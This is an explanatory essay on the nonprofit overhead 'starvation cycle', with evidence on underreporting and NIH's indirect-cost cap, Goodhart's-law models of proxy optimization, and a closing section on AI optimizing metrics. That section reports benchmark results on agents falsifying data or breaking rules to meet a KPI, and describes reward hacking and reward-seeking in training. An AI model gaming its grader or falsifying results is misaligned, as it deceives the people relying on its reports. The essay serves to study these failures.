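The funder could reasonably reply that Eastgate pays the same rent whether or not it wins this grant, so the extra cost of one more project may be well below $33,000. Meer makes a related point about small donations, which add little to a charity's fixed costs. But a cap that is fair for one additional grant can leave a charity unable to cover fixed costs such as rent if all its income comes on the same terms.

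Bridgespan analysed 20 high-performing nonprofits in 2016 and concluded that 10% to 20% for indirect costs was too low for most organizations. The nonprofits were not a random sample, but other evidence is consistent with that conclusion. One Bridgespan client added up its staff's hours and found that administering a government grant cost about 31% of the grant's value, although the funder allowed 13% for indirect costs. Lecy and Searing cite a national study in which 44% of nonprofits with government contracts said the payments did not cover the full cost of the work. That figure is self-reported, and nonprofits have an interest in saying that their funders pay too little.

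Managers report pressure less uniformly than the term "starvation cycle" suggests. In the Overhead Cost Project's survey, 36% of respondents felt pressure from government agencies, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations. Respondents could name several sources, so the share who felt pressure from at least one of these three is between 36% and 90%. *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits* (2004), one of the project's briefs, describes a case-study organization whose funder refused to renew a grant because the organization's overhead exceeded 30%. The funder had relied on the organization's tax return, which leaves out the value of donated space and services. Including them lowered the figure to 12%.

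### The US government's attempt to cap research overhead

The biggest recent dispute over indirect costs concerns medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research at universities and hospitals, and pays a percentage on top for indirect costs such as utilities, specialized laboratory equipment and clinical space (Bourque, Merrill and colleagues, 2026, *The NIH-Proposed 15 Percent Indirect Cost Rate Cap Is Out*). Each institution negotiates its own rate with the government. The typical rate for major research universities is 50% to 65%, according to *Courts and Congress Double-Lock NIH Indirect Cost Rate Protections* (Klein, 2026).

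In February 2025, NIH announced that it would pay all grantees 15% of eligible direct costs to cover indirect costs. Granted's *The 15% Cap That Almost Broke University Research* notes that the cap covered universities' existing awards as well as new grants, and that NIH gave three days' notice. A university with a 60% indirect cost rate and $1 million of eligible direct costs would have received $150,000 for indirect costs instead of $600,000. Granted cites an estimate that higher education would have lost $5.24 billion a year.

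NIH argued that as much of its money as possible should pay for research itself, and that private foundations often pay universities no more than 15% for overhead. A defender of the cap could add that an institution has little reason to economize on buildings if the government reimburses it for them. *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision Permanently Vacating and Prohibiting NIH* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives the institutions' side, which is that they have relied for decades on individually negotiated rates to pay for things that research needs but that can't be charged to any single project. Universities may also be able to accept 15% from a foundation only because NIH pays more, in which case the foundation's rate does not show what the research costs.

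A group of states and several associations of research institutions sued. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the policy within weeks, then permanently in April 2025. The Court of Appeals for the First Circuit unanimously upheld that ruling on January 5, 2026, Facilities Dive reports. According to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), the cap conflicted with federal rules on indirect cost rates and with language in the health department's annual spending laws that had prohibited such a cap since 2018. Congress added that language when it rejected the first Trump administration's proposal for a 10% cap in the 2018 budget, as Harvard Magazine's *U.S. Appeals Court Preserves NIH Research Funding* recounts.

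The administration did not appeal again, according to the College of American Pathologists' *NIH indirect cost cap blocked as administration declines appeal* (2026), but the president included the 15% cap in the 2027 budget proposal. Klein reports that Congress had already written a prohibition into the 2026 spending law. Negotiated rates therefore stay in place unless Congress changes them.

The judges decided whether NIH had the power to impose the cap, not whether 15% is enough to run a laboratory. Because they stopped the cap so early, nobody learned whether institutions would have cut waste or let their equipment decay.

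### Whether charities spend too little

*Getting What We Pay For* (Hager, Pollak and colleagues, 2004) reports examples of neglect from the Overhead Cost Project's nine case studies. One chief executive had to sweep out rainwater during the interview because the roof leaked. A literacy agency's furniture was so broken that its movers refused to carry it. Some organizations used mismatched secondhand computers that needed constant repair. Others had given the accounts to people with no financial training, and one of them told the researchers, "This is the first year we've known what the numbers are."

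The literacy agency had a poor database for tracking its students, and a domestic abuse agency could not track its clients at all. As a result, neither could give funders basic information about outcomes. Funders rely on overhead ratios partly because they lack such information, so this underinvestment helps keep the ratios in use. A foundation manager told Gregory and Howard that charities need money to build tracking systems, but many funders want to see results before giving any.

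Poor systems can be expensive without raising the overhead ratio. At one network of youth programs, Gregory and Howard found that program staff spent 25% of their time collecting data by hand. A charity would normally report those hours as program spending, while spending on a better database might count as overhead. Another organization calculated that investing in technology saved it $350,000 a year.

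Hager, Pollak and colleagues blame weak systems on small budgets and restricted grants. The three organizations with the weakest systems each spent less than $1.2 million a year and got about half their money from restricted government sources. The three with the strongest systems all spent more than $2 million and had few or no restricted contributions. One organization with a $40 million budget, 80% of it from restricted government sources, also had inadequate systems, so size is probably not the whole explanation. But nine cases are too few to show that small budgets or restricted grants caused the weak systems. A badly managed charity might have both poor computers and trouble attracting unrestricted gifts.

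The detailed accounts, including those of the computers and the furniture, come from the nine case studies. Gregory and Howard mention these details in the same passage as the project's 220,000 tax returns and 1,500 surveys, so a reader could easily conclude that such conditions are common.

Lecy and Searing looked for the cycle in a much larger dataset. They reasoned that if funders keep pushing overhead down, reported ratios should fall over time. In US tax returns from 1985 to 2007, the average ratio fell from 20.9% to 18.3%. After they adjusted for each organization's size and type of work, the ratio in 2007 was about 2.5 percentage points lower than in 1985, or roughly $25,000 a year on a $1 million budget. Administrative costs fell by more, from 19.1% of spending to 15.3%, while fundraising rose from 1.8% to 3%.

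Because the sample changed from year to year, Lecy and Searing checked the trend against a second database covering all nonprofits that filed returns between 1998 and 2003. They compared organizations with similar revenue and found that reported overhead had fallen for most of those with revenue above $100,000.

They also found that wages for ordinary staff and fees for accountants, lawyers and fundraisers took a smaller share of nonprofits' total spending than before, while executives' pay took a larger share. This may reflect a loss of capacity, but nonprofits may instead have hired their own accountants, obtained free legal help or given program managers executive titles. The wage figures also include people who deliver programs, and paying them less would raise the overhead ratio.

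The larger problem is that tax returns contain only what charities report. Lecy and Searing assume that the trend reflects both real cuts and changes in accounting, and acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two. Even real cuts were not necessarily harmful, because office computers became much cheaper and better between 1985 and 2007 and may have reduced the cost of some administrative work.

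Lecy and Searing cite research which found that nonprofits in the lowest fifth for administrative spending are more vulnerable to financial shocks, but this is also a correlation. In a review, Meer concludes that the existing research is insufficient to evaluate how the focus on overhead affects charities' operations. The claim that pressure causes harmful underspending is plausible and fits the case studies, but nobody has tested it with nearly the rigour of the donor experiments.

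### How much charities underreport

Few managers will tell a researcher that they understate their overhead, so Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa used a list experiment, in which no one has to answer the sensitive question on its own.

In a simple version, researchers divide managers at random into two groups. They ask one group a harmless question with a numerical answer, such as how many people sit on the charity's board. They ask the other group the same question plus a sensitive one, such as how many percentage points the charity takes off its overhead ratio when it reports. Managers in the second group give only the sum of their two answers. If the first group averages 12 and the second averages 22, the answers to the sensitive question must average about 10, since random assignment makes the groups alike in other ways. A manager who answers 22 hasn't admitted to underreporting, because the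 charity might have 22 board members and report its overhead accurately.

Kim and colleagues' 2024 study, also called *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, used a more elaborate form called the item sum double-list technique. This design uses two harmless lists, and each group gets the sensitive question with a different one. Every respondent therefore answers the sensitive question, and the researchers get two estimates to compare. They estimated that managers may lower their reported ratios by about 10 percentage points, with a range of 7 to 16.

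An average of 10 points could mean that every charity underreports by 10, or that half underreport by 20 and the rest report honestly. The method also depends on managers adding up truthfully. Random assignment lets the experiment measure underreporting but not identify its cause. Kim and colleagues relied on managers for the cause, who said that low ratios help them compete for funding.

If charities now hide about 10 percentage points of overhead on their tax returns, and hid only 7 or 8 in 1985, the change in reporting would account for the whole decline that Lecy and Searing found, without any change in real spending. Nobody knows the 1985 figure, so this is only a possibility.

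Gregory and Howard found similar gaps in the accounts of the four youth charities they studied. The charities reported overhead of 13% to 22%, but actually spent 17% to 35%. The Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project's tax data are also hard to believe. More than a third of the organizations reported no fundraising costs, and one in eight reported no management costs. The project's guide for boards mentions a charity that spent more than $500,000 on fundraising and reported zero.

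Some of this misreporting comes from confusion. Only three of the nine case-study organizations had a system for recording how staff spent their time, and only one used it to divide costs between categories. At most of the others, one or two people estimated the split once a year. Two of the nine had wrongly reported zero fundraising costs on returns prepared by outside professionals, though a zero can be legitimate if a linked organization pays the overhead. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* attributes the project's findings to misunderstood rules and weak accounting as well as bad incentives.

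The project's researchers thought incentives mattered because virtually all the errors they found made overhead look smaller, whereas we might expect honest mistakes to go in both directions. This is suggestive, but a charity that keeps no time records may put everyone's salary under programs out of habit, which always lowers the overhead ratio. Better evidence comes from studies that compare charities under different amounts of pressure. Lecy and Searing cite research in which charities moved more costs from overhead to programs as pressure from donors grew, and fewer when regulators watched more closely. One agency in the case studies planned to change how it allocated costs because its peers were reporting lower overhead.

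Managers' pay may also affect whether charities misreport their spending. In an experiment described in UT News' *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020), participants played managers who could inflate the reported share of spending that went to programs before donors saw it. The researchers varied whether the charity job paid more or less than an alternative. People who took the lower-paid job cared more about the mission on average, while many who took the higher-paid one did so for the money. This might lend some support to donors who insist on modest salaries, but a laboratory game leaves out the auditors, boards and colleagues who would notice a false figure in a real charity.

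### Whether low reports lower expectations

The cycle continues only if funders believe the low overhead figures and expect lower overhead because of them. This is the least tested part of the cycle. The 2001 survey recorded donors' expectations at a single point in time, and testing whether expectations fall after charities report lower overhead would require following the same funders for years.

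Funders may not trust low overhead ratios. Gregory and Howard write that many funders know the reported figures are artificially low. Kim and colleagues asked managers to judge charities from descriptions and found considerable distrust of low ratios. A funder who shares that distrust could add ten points to every ratio before comparing it with a ceiling. Some funders have also raised the amount they pay toward overhead. In 2016 the Ford Foundation doubled its rate for indirect costs to 20% of direct costs, and its president, Darren Walker, called the existing arrangement a "charade".

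The timing of the decline in overhead reported on tax returns also does not fit a self-feeding cycle well. In Lecy and Searing's adjusted figures, about three quarters of the net decline from 1985 to 2007 had happened by 1993, before GuideStar and Charity Navigator made overhead figures easy for donors to find. The ratio reached its lowest point in 2003, about 3 percentage points below its 1985 level, then rose by almost half a point by 2007. That rise is small enough to be noise, but a self-feeding cycle should have pushed the ratio lower. Perhaps charities had little left to cut by then, or had already moved as many costs out of overhead as their accountants would allow.

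## Why can improving a metric damage what it leaves out?

Improving a metric can damage what it leaves out because both usually depend on the same time and money. A charity that spends another $10,000 on tutoring can't also spend it on training tutors. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this competition does serious harm, how bad the harm can get, and why it may take years to appear. In their models, the damage can occur even if everyone is honest. The models can't show how many charities have cut too much, which is still the weak point in the evidence for the starvation cycle.

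### Rewards for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the basic skills that standardized tests cover. Earlier models of incentive pay could not represent this dispute because they gave the worker only one task.

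Suppose Eastgate's tutors divide their effort between sessions with children, which the charity can count, and lesson preparation, which it can't. Eastgate pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each session. A tutor keeps adding effort to each task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the tiredness or lost free time. Preparation earns no extra pay, so the tutor stops preparing when it is no longer pleasant. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a tutor on a fixed wage still prepares some lessons.

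Whether the bonus reduces preparation depends on how each task affects the cost of the other. The tasks are substitutes if an extra session makes the next hour of preparation more tiring. They are complements if a session makes preparation easier, perhaps because the tutor now knows what the child finds difficult. In the model, each extra session changes preparation by

−C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

C₁₂ is the amount that an extra session adds to the cost of one more hour of preparation. It is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. C₂₂ is the amount that an extra hour of preparation adds to the cost of the next one. The bonus that produces the most value overall is

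best bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + risk term)

B₁ and B₂ measure how much a little more of each task is worth to the employer. The risk term grows when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes uncertain pay.

Suppose an extra session is worth $30 to Eastgate, an extra hour of preparation is worth $40, and the tutors don't mind risk, so the risk term is zero. If each extra session displaces half an hour of preparation, the best bonus is $30 − $20 = $10. If it displaces 48 minutes, the formula gives −$2, and Eastgate should pay no bonus, even though it values the sessions and can count them perfectly. If each extra session leads to an extra half hour of preparation, the best bonus is $50, which is more than the session is worth.

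In the most extreme case, the tutor cares only about the total number of hours. A tutor who is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage will divide them however Eastgate asks. If Eastgate adds even a tiny bonus for sessions, the tutor will spend all 40 hours on sessions. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract in this case if the unmeasured task is essential. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder in a hurry would neglect both. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often include penalties or rewards for timing.

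The same reasoning applies to equipment. Accountants usually value a machine by a fixed depreciation schedule, so neglecting it does not change the accounts. An employee who earns a bonus for output has a reason to run the employer's machine hard and skip maintenance, while a worker who owns the machine bears the loss from neglecting it. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore expect weaker bonuses where the employer owns the assets. They cite fast-food chains, where franchise owners paid the chain at most 10% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory, although chains may have other reasons to treat owners and employees differently.

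The distinction between substitutes and complements may also help explain the English emergency departments that Kelman and Friedman studied, where waits fell without detectable harm elsewhere. Treating patients faster may have helped other parts of the hospital, or the hospitals may have used time they had previously wasted.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents, which don't get tired but have only a finite amount of computation to spend. They give every aspect of the work a weight that determines how much of this budget it attracts. If the evaluation covers an aspect, its weight is

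λr + (1 − λ)w

and if the evaluation omits it, its weight is only

(1 − λ)w

Here w is the aspect's true importance, r is the credit the evaluation gives for it, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The higher λ is, the more the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose an agent has 100 hours of computation to divide between two equally important aspects of a task, and the evaluation measures only one of them. Set r and w to 1, and let the quality of each aspect rise with the square root of the time spent, so returns diminish. The ideal split is 50 hours each. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 hours on the measured aspect and 20 on the other, and total quality is about 5% below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, it spends 99 hours on the measured aspect and 1 on the other, and total quality is 23% below the ideal.

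Wang and Huang prove that an agent always falls short of the ideal if its evaluation is incomplete and influences it at all. Such an agent can still leave its owner better off than before. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether using the agent would make the owner worse off, which the owner needs to know before deciding.

### What happens when optimization doesn't stop

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that a person values. The person gives an AI system a proxy that covers only some of them, and the system gradually changes the world to raise the proxy's value.

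One of the paper's examples is a website that recommends content to its users. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

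Suppose revenue and engagement start at an invented value of 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at an invented value of 7 each and can't fall below zero. The proxy score is 2 and the total value is 16. At first, the AI system does what its designers would want, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the other two are plentiful. When all four reach 5, the proxy score is 10 and the total value is 20, the highest possible. But the system continues because the proxy score can still rise. It finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The proxy score and the total value are then both 14.1, so the total is lower than it was at the start.

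The result rests on several assumptions:

- The person values every attribute and always prefers more of each.
- The attributes share a limit, so that beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute, rises with every attribute it includes, and never changes.
- The AI system keeps raising the proxy as far as it can, and nothing else restricts it.

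If the process settles at a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute further and use the resources to raise one that the metric includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the person may still gain overall if the minimum is tolerable.

The proof that the person eventually loses requires two further conditions. First, an omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. Second, for any level of value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each further gain in revenue adds less value while each further loss of well-being does at least as much harm. If both conditions hold, the total value eventually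 falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers put in the proxy.

Real charities rarely meet all these assumptions. Auditors require a minimum standard of bookkeeping, and tutors may quit if conditions get bad enough. A funder may also change its criteria after a few years. The theorem is more relevant to an organization that keeps one target for a long time and gives a person or AI system wide powers and strong reasons to pursue it.

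### When rare errors decide who comes top

The website's proxy measured revenue and engagement accurately, but real metrics also contain errors. When a funder selects only the very best scores, the largest errors can matter more than typical ones.

Imagine a foundation that scores 1,000 charities. Their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version, every score contains a modest error of up to 0.17 in either direction. In the other version, 990 scores are exactly right, but ten charities, unrelated to their quality, have scores that are too high by 1. The correlation between score and quality is about 0.95 in both versions. The foundation funds the charities with the highest scores, and their average quality is as follows:

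| Share of charities funded | Many modest errors | Ten large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Top 1% | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The two versions look almost the same until the foundation becomes very selective. If it funds only ten charities in the second version, it picks the ten with wrong scores. Their average quality is 0.5, which the foundation could have achieved by choosing at random.

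El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this effect for whole families of distributions. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G among the candidates with the highest M. The answer depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With a normal distribution, errors above four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than errors above two. With a power law, doubling the size reduces the frequency by the same factor however large the errors already are. For one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, that factor is only about six.

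If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, stricter selection first raises the average quality of the chosen candidates, then sharply lowers it until it returns to the average for no selection at all, as it did for the foundation. Over some range, M and G are also negatively correlated among the top candidates, so a higher score tends to indicate a worse candidate. A weak candidate needs a larger error than a good one to get into that group, and under the same power law, errors above any large size x average about 1.67x. Weak candidates therefore tend to exceed the threshold by more and score higher than better ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart, and use "weak" when further selection is merely useless.

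They also offer a rule of thumb for long-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. With a correlation of 0.99, a funder should select no less than the top 14% of candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is just under half. Selection can be far stricter when errors are normally distributed. At a correlation of 0.99, their approximate formula allows a funder to pick one candidate in about 50 billion before the measure loses its value.

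The effect also depends on how often the goal itself takes extreme values. If a few charities are hundreds of times more effective than the rest, and measurement errors of that size are much rarer, a very high score probably reflects very effective work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this case the correlation between score and effectiveness approaches 1 among the top candidates, so selecting strongly on the score is the right policy.

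*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds a similar pattern in the mathematics of training language models. Developers often use a reward model to score a language model's answers as a proxy for human judgement. If the scoring errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are relatively common, a language model can earn extremely high scores and be no more useful than before the training. If the errors have light tails and are unrelated to usefulness, training can keep increasing usefulness. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open-source reward models, and these looked mostly light-tailed, but they warn that real errors are probably related to usefulness.

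That warning also applies to charities. A charity that does poor work has more reason to inflate its figures than one that does good work. The Cancer Fund of America, which inflated its figures for donated goods, is an example. A funder looking for exceptional ratios would be more likely to find a charity like this than one that made an honest accounting mistake.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, raising the measure still raises the goal. When the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, each extra point on the measure raises the goal by about 0.8 points. The very top candidates are still excellent, although the correlation between measure and goal among them shrinks to zero because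 their scores are too close together to rank them reliably. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

They also construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal's value is low. As selection gets stricter, that value falls to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the rule that heavier tails are worse fails for at least some errors that depend on the goal.

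Building on this work, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should limit optimization on principle because they can't predict when more of it will become harmful. Nobody can write down everything that people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can calculate the errors in its objective or know the tail of their distribution in advance. Maier and colleagues also consider strong Goodhart a plausible default for such systems. This is a judgement because, as they acknowledge, mathematicians have proved their results only for particular distributions. A foundation has an easier task than an AI developer because it can visit its ten finalists and look for large errors before it pays them.

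### Why the damage can take years to appear

None of these models includes a delay between a cut and its consequences. The following one does, with invented numbers. A charity has a budget of 100 a year and spends m of it on maintenance, which it reports as overhead. K stands for the condition of its equipment and skills, and starts at 1. Each year,

output = (100 − m) × K

next year's K = 0.8K + 0.01m

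K loses a fifth of its value every year, and maintenance restores value. If the charity spends 20 on maintenance, it replaces exactly what K loses, so K stays at 1 and output stays at 80.

Now suppose the charity cuts maintenance to 10 and spends the savings on its programs. Its overhead ratio falls from 20% to 10% and stays there. Output rises to 90 in the first year, because the equipment is still in good condition, then falls to 81, 73.8 and 68.0 over the next three years. It eventually approaches 45.

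In many organizations, output depends less heavily on the condition of the equipment. Tutors can work around a slow computer for a long time. To represent this, replace K in the output formula with K^0.25, so that a 10% fall in K reduces output by less than 3%:

| Year | No cut | Cut, output depends on K | Cut, output depends on K^0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 81.0 | 87.7 |
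| 3 | 80 | 73.8 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 80 | 68.0 | 83.9 |
| 7 | 80 | 56.8 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 80 | 54.4 | 79.4 |
| Long run | 80 | 45.0 | 75.7 |

In the last column, the cut looks good for seven years, and the charity's total output since the cut stays ahead for 18 years. A director who made the cut and left after five years could truthfully claim to have halved overhead and raised output every year, compared with no cut. Someone who checked the results after three years would judge the cut correctly for the charity in the middle column but wrongly for the one in the last column. The charity whose equipment matters less loses less in the end, but the cut appears to work for much longer.

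Reversing the cut is also unattractive because it lowers output at first. Suppose the charity in the middle column returns to spending 20 on maintenance after four years. Its output falls from 68.0 to 56.4 in the next year, because it has moved money out of its programs and its equipment is still poor. If it had continued the cut, it would have produced 63.4. From the following year onwards, it produces more than it would have with the cut, but output takes another seven years to get back to 76.

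Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, looked at why so many companies fail to benefit from well-known methods of improving their operations. They concluded that the trouble came from how a new improvement effort interacts with the rest of the organization, and had little to do with the specific method. Their work led to the theory of the capability trap, in which managers under pressure for quick results get people to work harder and spend less on maintenance and learning. The organization's abilities then decline, results get worse, and managers increase the pressure. *The Capability Trap* extends the theory beyond factories and suggests that the American health care system and the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis are further examples.

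A small change to the model above produces this trap. Suppose a funder requires an output of 80 every year, and the manager spends whatever is left on maintenance. If K is 1, 20 is left and K stays the same. If an accident reduces K to 0.95, the manager has to spend 84.2 on programs and has only 15.8 left. K then falls further, and maintenance drops to 12.8 and then 7.3 over the next two years. In the fourth year, the charity can't reach 80 even if it spends nothing on maintenance. If K had started at 1.05, 23.8 would have been left for maintenance and K would have grown.

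*Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad et al., 2016) models a similar threshold in companies that cut long-term investment to meet quarterly earnings targets. Above the threshold, these cuts smooth revenue and cash flow and do little lasting harm, but below it they can start an accelerating decline. The model is meant to explain a puzzle the paper finds in earlier research. People blame short-term thinking for disasters such as the decline of the American car industry, yet a significant body of research suggests that companies are often rewarded for sacrificing long-term investment. A threshold would reconcile these findings, since most companies could make such cuts safely and a few would collapse. It would also make past success a poor guide for managers, because the same cut may be harmless one year and disastrous after a year of bad luck.

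### When improving a metric is harmless or useful

Some spending is waste. If Eastgate pays for two accounting systems and uses only one, cancelling the other improves its overhead ratio and harms nobody.

A charity can also spend too much on something useful. In the version of the maintenance model with K^0.25, the best long-run level of maintenance is 20. A charity that spends 30 produces 77.5 a year. If it cuts maintenance to 20, its output jumps to 88.5 and then settles at 80, a permanent gain. If it then cuts maintenance to 10, output jumps to 90 but settles at 75.7. Both cuts raise output by 10 or 11 in the first year and reduce the overhead ratio by ten points, so a director can't tell from the first year's figures which cut will lower output in the long run.

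If output depends fully on K, the best level of maintenance is 50. The charity that spent 20 was already neglecting its equipment before it cut anything, and spending more on maintenance would have helped it. These exact levels apply only to the model, but the pattern resembles Altamimi and Liu's results for arts organizations, where attendance was highest at a moderate level of overhead.

Pressure on a metric is also useful when the thing it measures has had too little attention. The website was in this situation at first, when revenue and engagement were scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy improves total value, at least for small changes, if it contains the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. The AI system must also avoid wasting resources, so that whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes to the ones in the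 proxy. As priorities change, people need to update the proxy or stop the system, which they can do only if it works slowly enough for them to react. The system is also safe if it can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, but this is hard to arrange without a complete list of them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a related result called Goldilocks' law. However little information people can give an AI system about what they want, some proxy improves on the present situation if they constrain the system's capabilities enough. With the same proxy, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe. The theorem is encouraging for modest uses of metrics, but knowing that a safe level of pressure exists doesn't tell people what that level is.

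Employers can sometimes avoid the conflict between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and paying bonuses mainly to the first. Holmström said in his 2016 Nobel lecture that performance pay works better in stable industries and in jobs where success is easy to quantify (Baskin, *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives*). A food bank could probably pay its packers by the parcel if someone opened a few parcels to check them. Paying tutors by the session would be riskier for Eastgate, because a badly prepared session counts the same as a good one.

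## What changes when an AI system does the optimizing?

An AI system that improves a metric can damage unmeasured work in the same ways a human manager can, because it draws on the same limited time and money. It may also search for savings more widely, act faster, and repeat one mistake across many organizations. Tests show that many AI agents break rules to reach a KPI, and that training can make a model aim at whatever its grader rewards. There is much less evidence about what an organization loses when its AI systems follow every rule.

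### Three ways to lose capacity while following instructions

Some organizations use AI only to make forecasts. Suppose Eastgate has ten tutors, and each session includes 50 minutes of teaching. Five tutors then spend 5 minutes writing notes for whoever teaches the child next, and the other five spend 15. A model trained on records of these sessions forecasts that a session takes 60 minutes, the correct average, and Eastgate's manager makes that the standard. The slower tutors shorten their notes to meet it, while the faster ones change nothing, so the average falls to 57.5 minutes. That becomes the next forecast and standard. After a few more rounds, every session takes about 55 minutes and the long notes have disappeared, although nobody told the tutors to write less.

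The forecast's error also shrinks from five minutes per session to almost nothing, so anyone who judged the model by its accuracy would think it was improving. The starvation cycle works in much the same way, since the overhead that charities report becomes the standard for other charities.

In other organizations, an AI system decides who does what. Suppose Eastgate grows to 20 tutors, who each work 30 hours a week and teach for 27. They spend the other three helping new colleagues or covering for sick ones, but the calendar shows that time as free. A scheduling system instructed to minimize free time fills those hours with sessions, and Eastgate's teaching rises from 540 hours a week to 600.

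Before the change, if two tutors fell ill, their 18 colleagues had exactly enough free time to take over all 54 hours of their sessions. Under the new schedule, the same absences force Eastgate to cancel 60 hours. It still teaches 540 hours that week, as many as before, so the total does not reveal a problem. But some children miss sessions they were expecting, and new tutors get no help in any week. A system that allocates money could treat a reserve fund the same way, because the fund appears unused until there is an unexpected expense, such as a broken boiler.

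An AI agent has more freedom, because the manager specifies a result and the agent chooses the steps. Suppose the manager tells an agent to cut the cost of a tutoring hour by 10% without breaking any law, contract or written policy. A busy manager might have looked at the 20 largest items in the budget, but the agent goes through all 300. It ends the support contract for the tracking system, moves sessions to a cheaper building across town, and stops paying tutors to attend a monthly meeting. Each saving is small and legal, and the manager approves them all. Even with a rule protecting the training budget, the agent could still have given up the room where the training took place.

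When a forecast becomes the standard, staff make the cuts themselves, so a log of the AI system's actions would contain nothing suspicious. A scheduling system records its choices, but it can only choose from options that somebody designed. An agent can find cuts that nobody at the charity had considered, which makes it more useful but also harder to restrict with a list of rules.

### What agents do when a rule blocks the KPI

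Researchers have mostly tested a more obvious failure, in which an agent breaks a rule to reach its target. The ODCV-Bench benchmark has 40 scenarios in which an agent works at a command line in a simulated organization and has to meet a KPI. In some, the agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results pass a statistical threshold, and writes a report. If the results fall short, it can report that or change the data.

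Each scenario has two framings. In the mandated version, the agent is ordered to ensure the organization meets the target, while in the incentivized version, the KPI is only presented as an expectation or a condition of success. Four AI models rate the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 5, and a median rating of 3 or more counts as a violation. All four judges are also among the 12 models tested.

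In the latest version of the benchmark, violation rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had a rate of at least 25%. Models broke the rules somewhat more often under direct orders than under incentives. Across 473 pairs of runs, they did so only under the direct order in 50 pairs, only under the incentive in 30, under both in 109 and under neither in 284. A manager who used incentives instead of direct orders would therefore reduce the risk of violations only a little.

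Newer models were not reliably better. When the researchers compared nine models with their predecessors, the rate had fallen in five families and risen in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance, a rise from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and one from 6.3% to 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT models.

The benchmark's designers describe it as a stress test and warn against treating its results as failure rates for real deployments. The scenarios are synthetic and leave out long-term memory, lasting relationships with users, and the feedback an organization would normally give. The designers gave every agent the same set of tools, and they did not measure how much the results vary between repeated runs or have a human check the AI judges' scores.

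For a charity like Eastgate, the benchmark's main limitation is that it tests rule-breaking, and a charity can be hollowed out lawfully. Claude Opus 4.7's score is good evidence that the model would not falsify Eastgate's accounts under similar pressure, but it does not show whether the model would cancel the support contract or the monthly meeting, because neither cancellation would have counted as a violation.

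### Training that teaches models to please their grader

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards doing the task well.

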